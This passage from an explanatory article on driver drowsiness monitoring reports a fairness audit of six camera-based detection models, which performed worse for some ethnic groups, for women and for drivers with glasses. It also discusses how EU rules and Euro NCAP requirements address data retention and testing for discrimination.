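The EU's drowsiness regulation reduces this risk by limiting what the system may continuously record and keep. Consumer Reports similarly recommends that driver-monitoring sensors collect only what they need, process it inside the car, and send nothing to the manufacturer or data brokers. Keeping the data in the car would also make it harder for outside researchers to count false alarms, unless drivers agreed to share their data.

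### Who gets less protection?

A system can pass a test of average performance while working badly for some groups. Catalink, a company in the ALFIE project, tested six camera-based drowsiness models for such differences and reported the results in November 2026. Five were publicly available, and Catalink built the sixth. It tested each model on full camera images and on images cropped to the face, for a total of 12 configurations.

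The test used about 2,000 images from three public driving datasets, half of alert drivers and half of drowsy ones. Five people labelled each driver's apparent ethnicity and gender, and whether the driver had glasses or facial hair. Catalink compared the groups using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

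In every configuration, the gap between the ethnic groups with the best and worst results was between 27 and 42 points out of 100. African and Middle Eastern drivers most often had the worst results. The differences for other characteristics were smaller:

- Models detected drowsiness significantly better in men than in women in 7 of the 12 configurations.
- They did significantly worse with drivers who wore glasses in 9 of 12.
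- They did significantly better with bearded drivers in 9 of 12, although a beard should not make drowsiness easier to see.

The result for beards suggests that the models had learned accidental patterns in their training data. The test data might also explain some of the gaps. For example, if most images of one group came from a dataset with poor lighting, a model could do worse on that group because of the lighting rather than ethnicity. The audit did not test production cars, so its figures may not apply directly to them.

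Overall accuracy can hide dangerous differences between groups. One model missed 31% of drowsy women but only 15% of drowsy men. Fairness scores can also mislead. The two models with the best average fairness scores performed close to random guessing, which is equally inaccurate for every group.

The AI Act classes AI safety components in vehicles as high-risk, so ALFIE expects it to make developers test for discrimination. However, most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to vehicles and have to come through future changes to vehicle law. Euro NCAP already requires monitoring to work for drivers aged 16 to 80 and of all skin types, including those with beards or ordinary glasses. But a system can work for every group and still be less accurate for some, for example by missing twice as many drowsy women as men.

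Heart-based systems need similar audits because HRV differs with age and sex. The EU's minimum trial requires only ten drowsy episodes in total, which is far too few for such an audit. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 31% versus 15% would require roughly 110 drowsy episodes each from women and men, assuming the episodes were independent.
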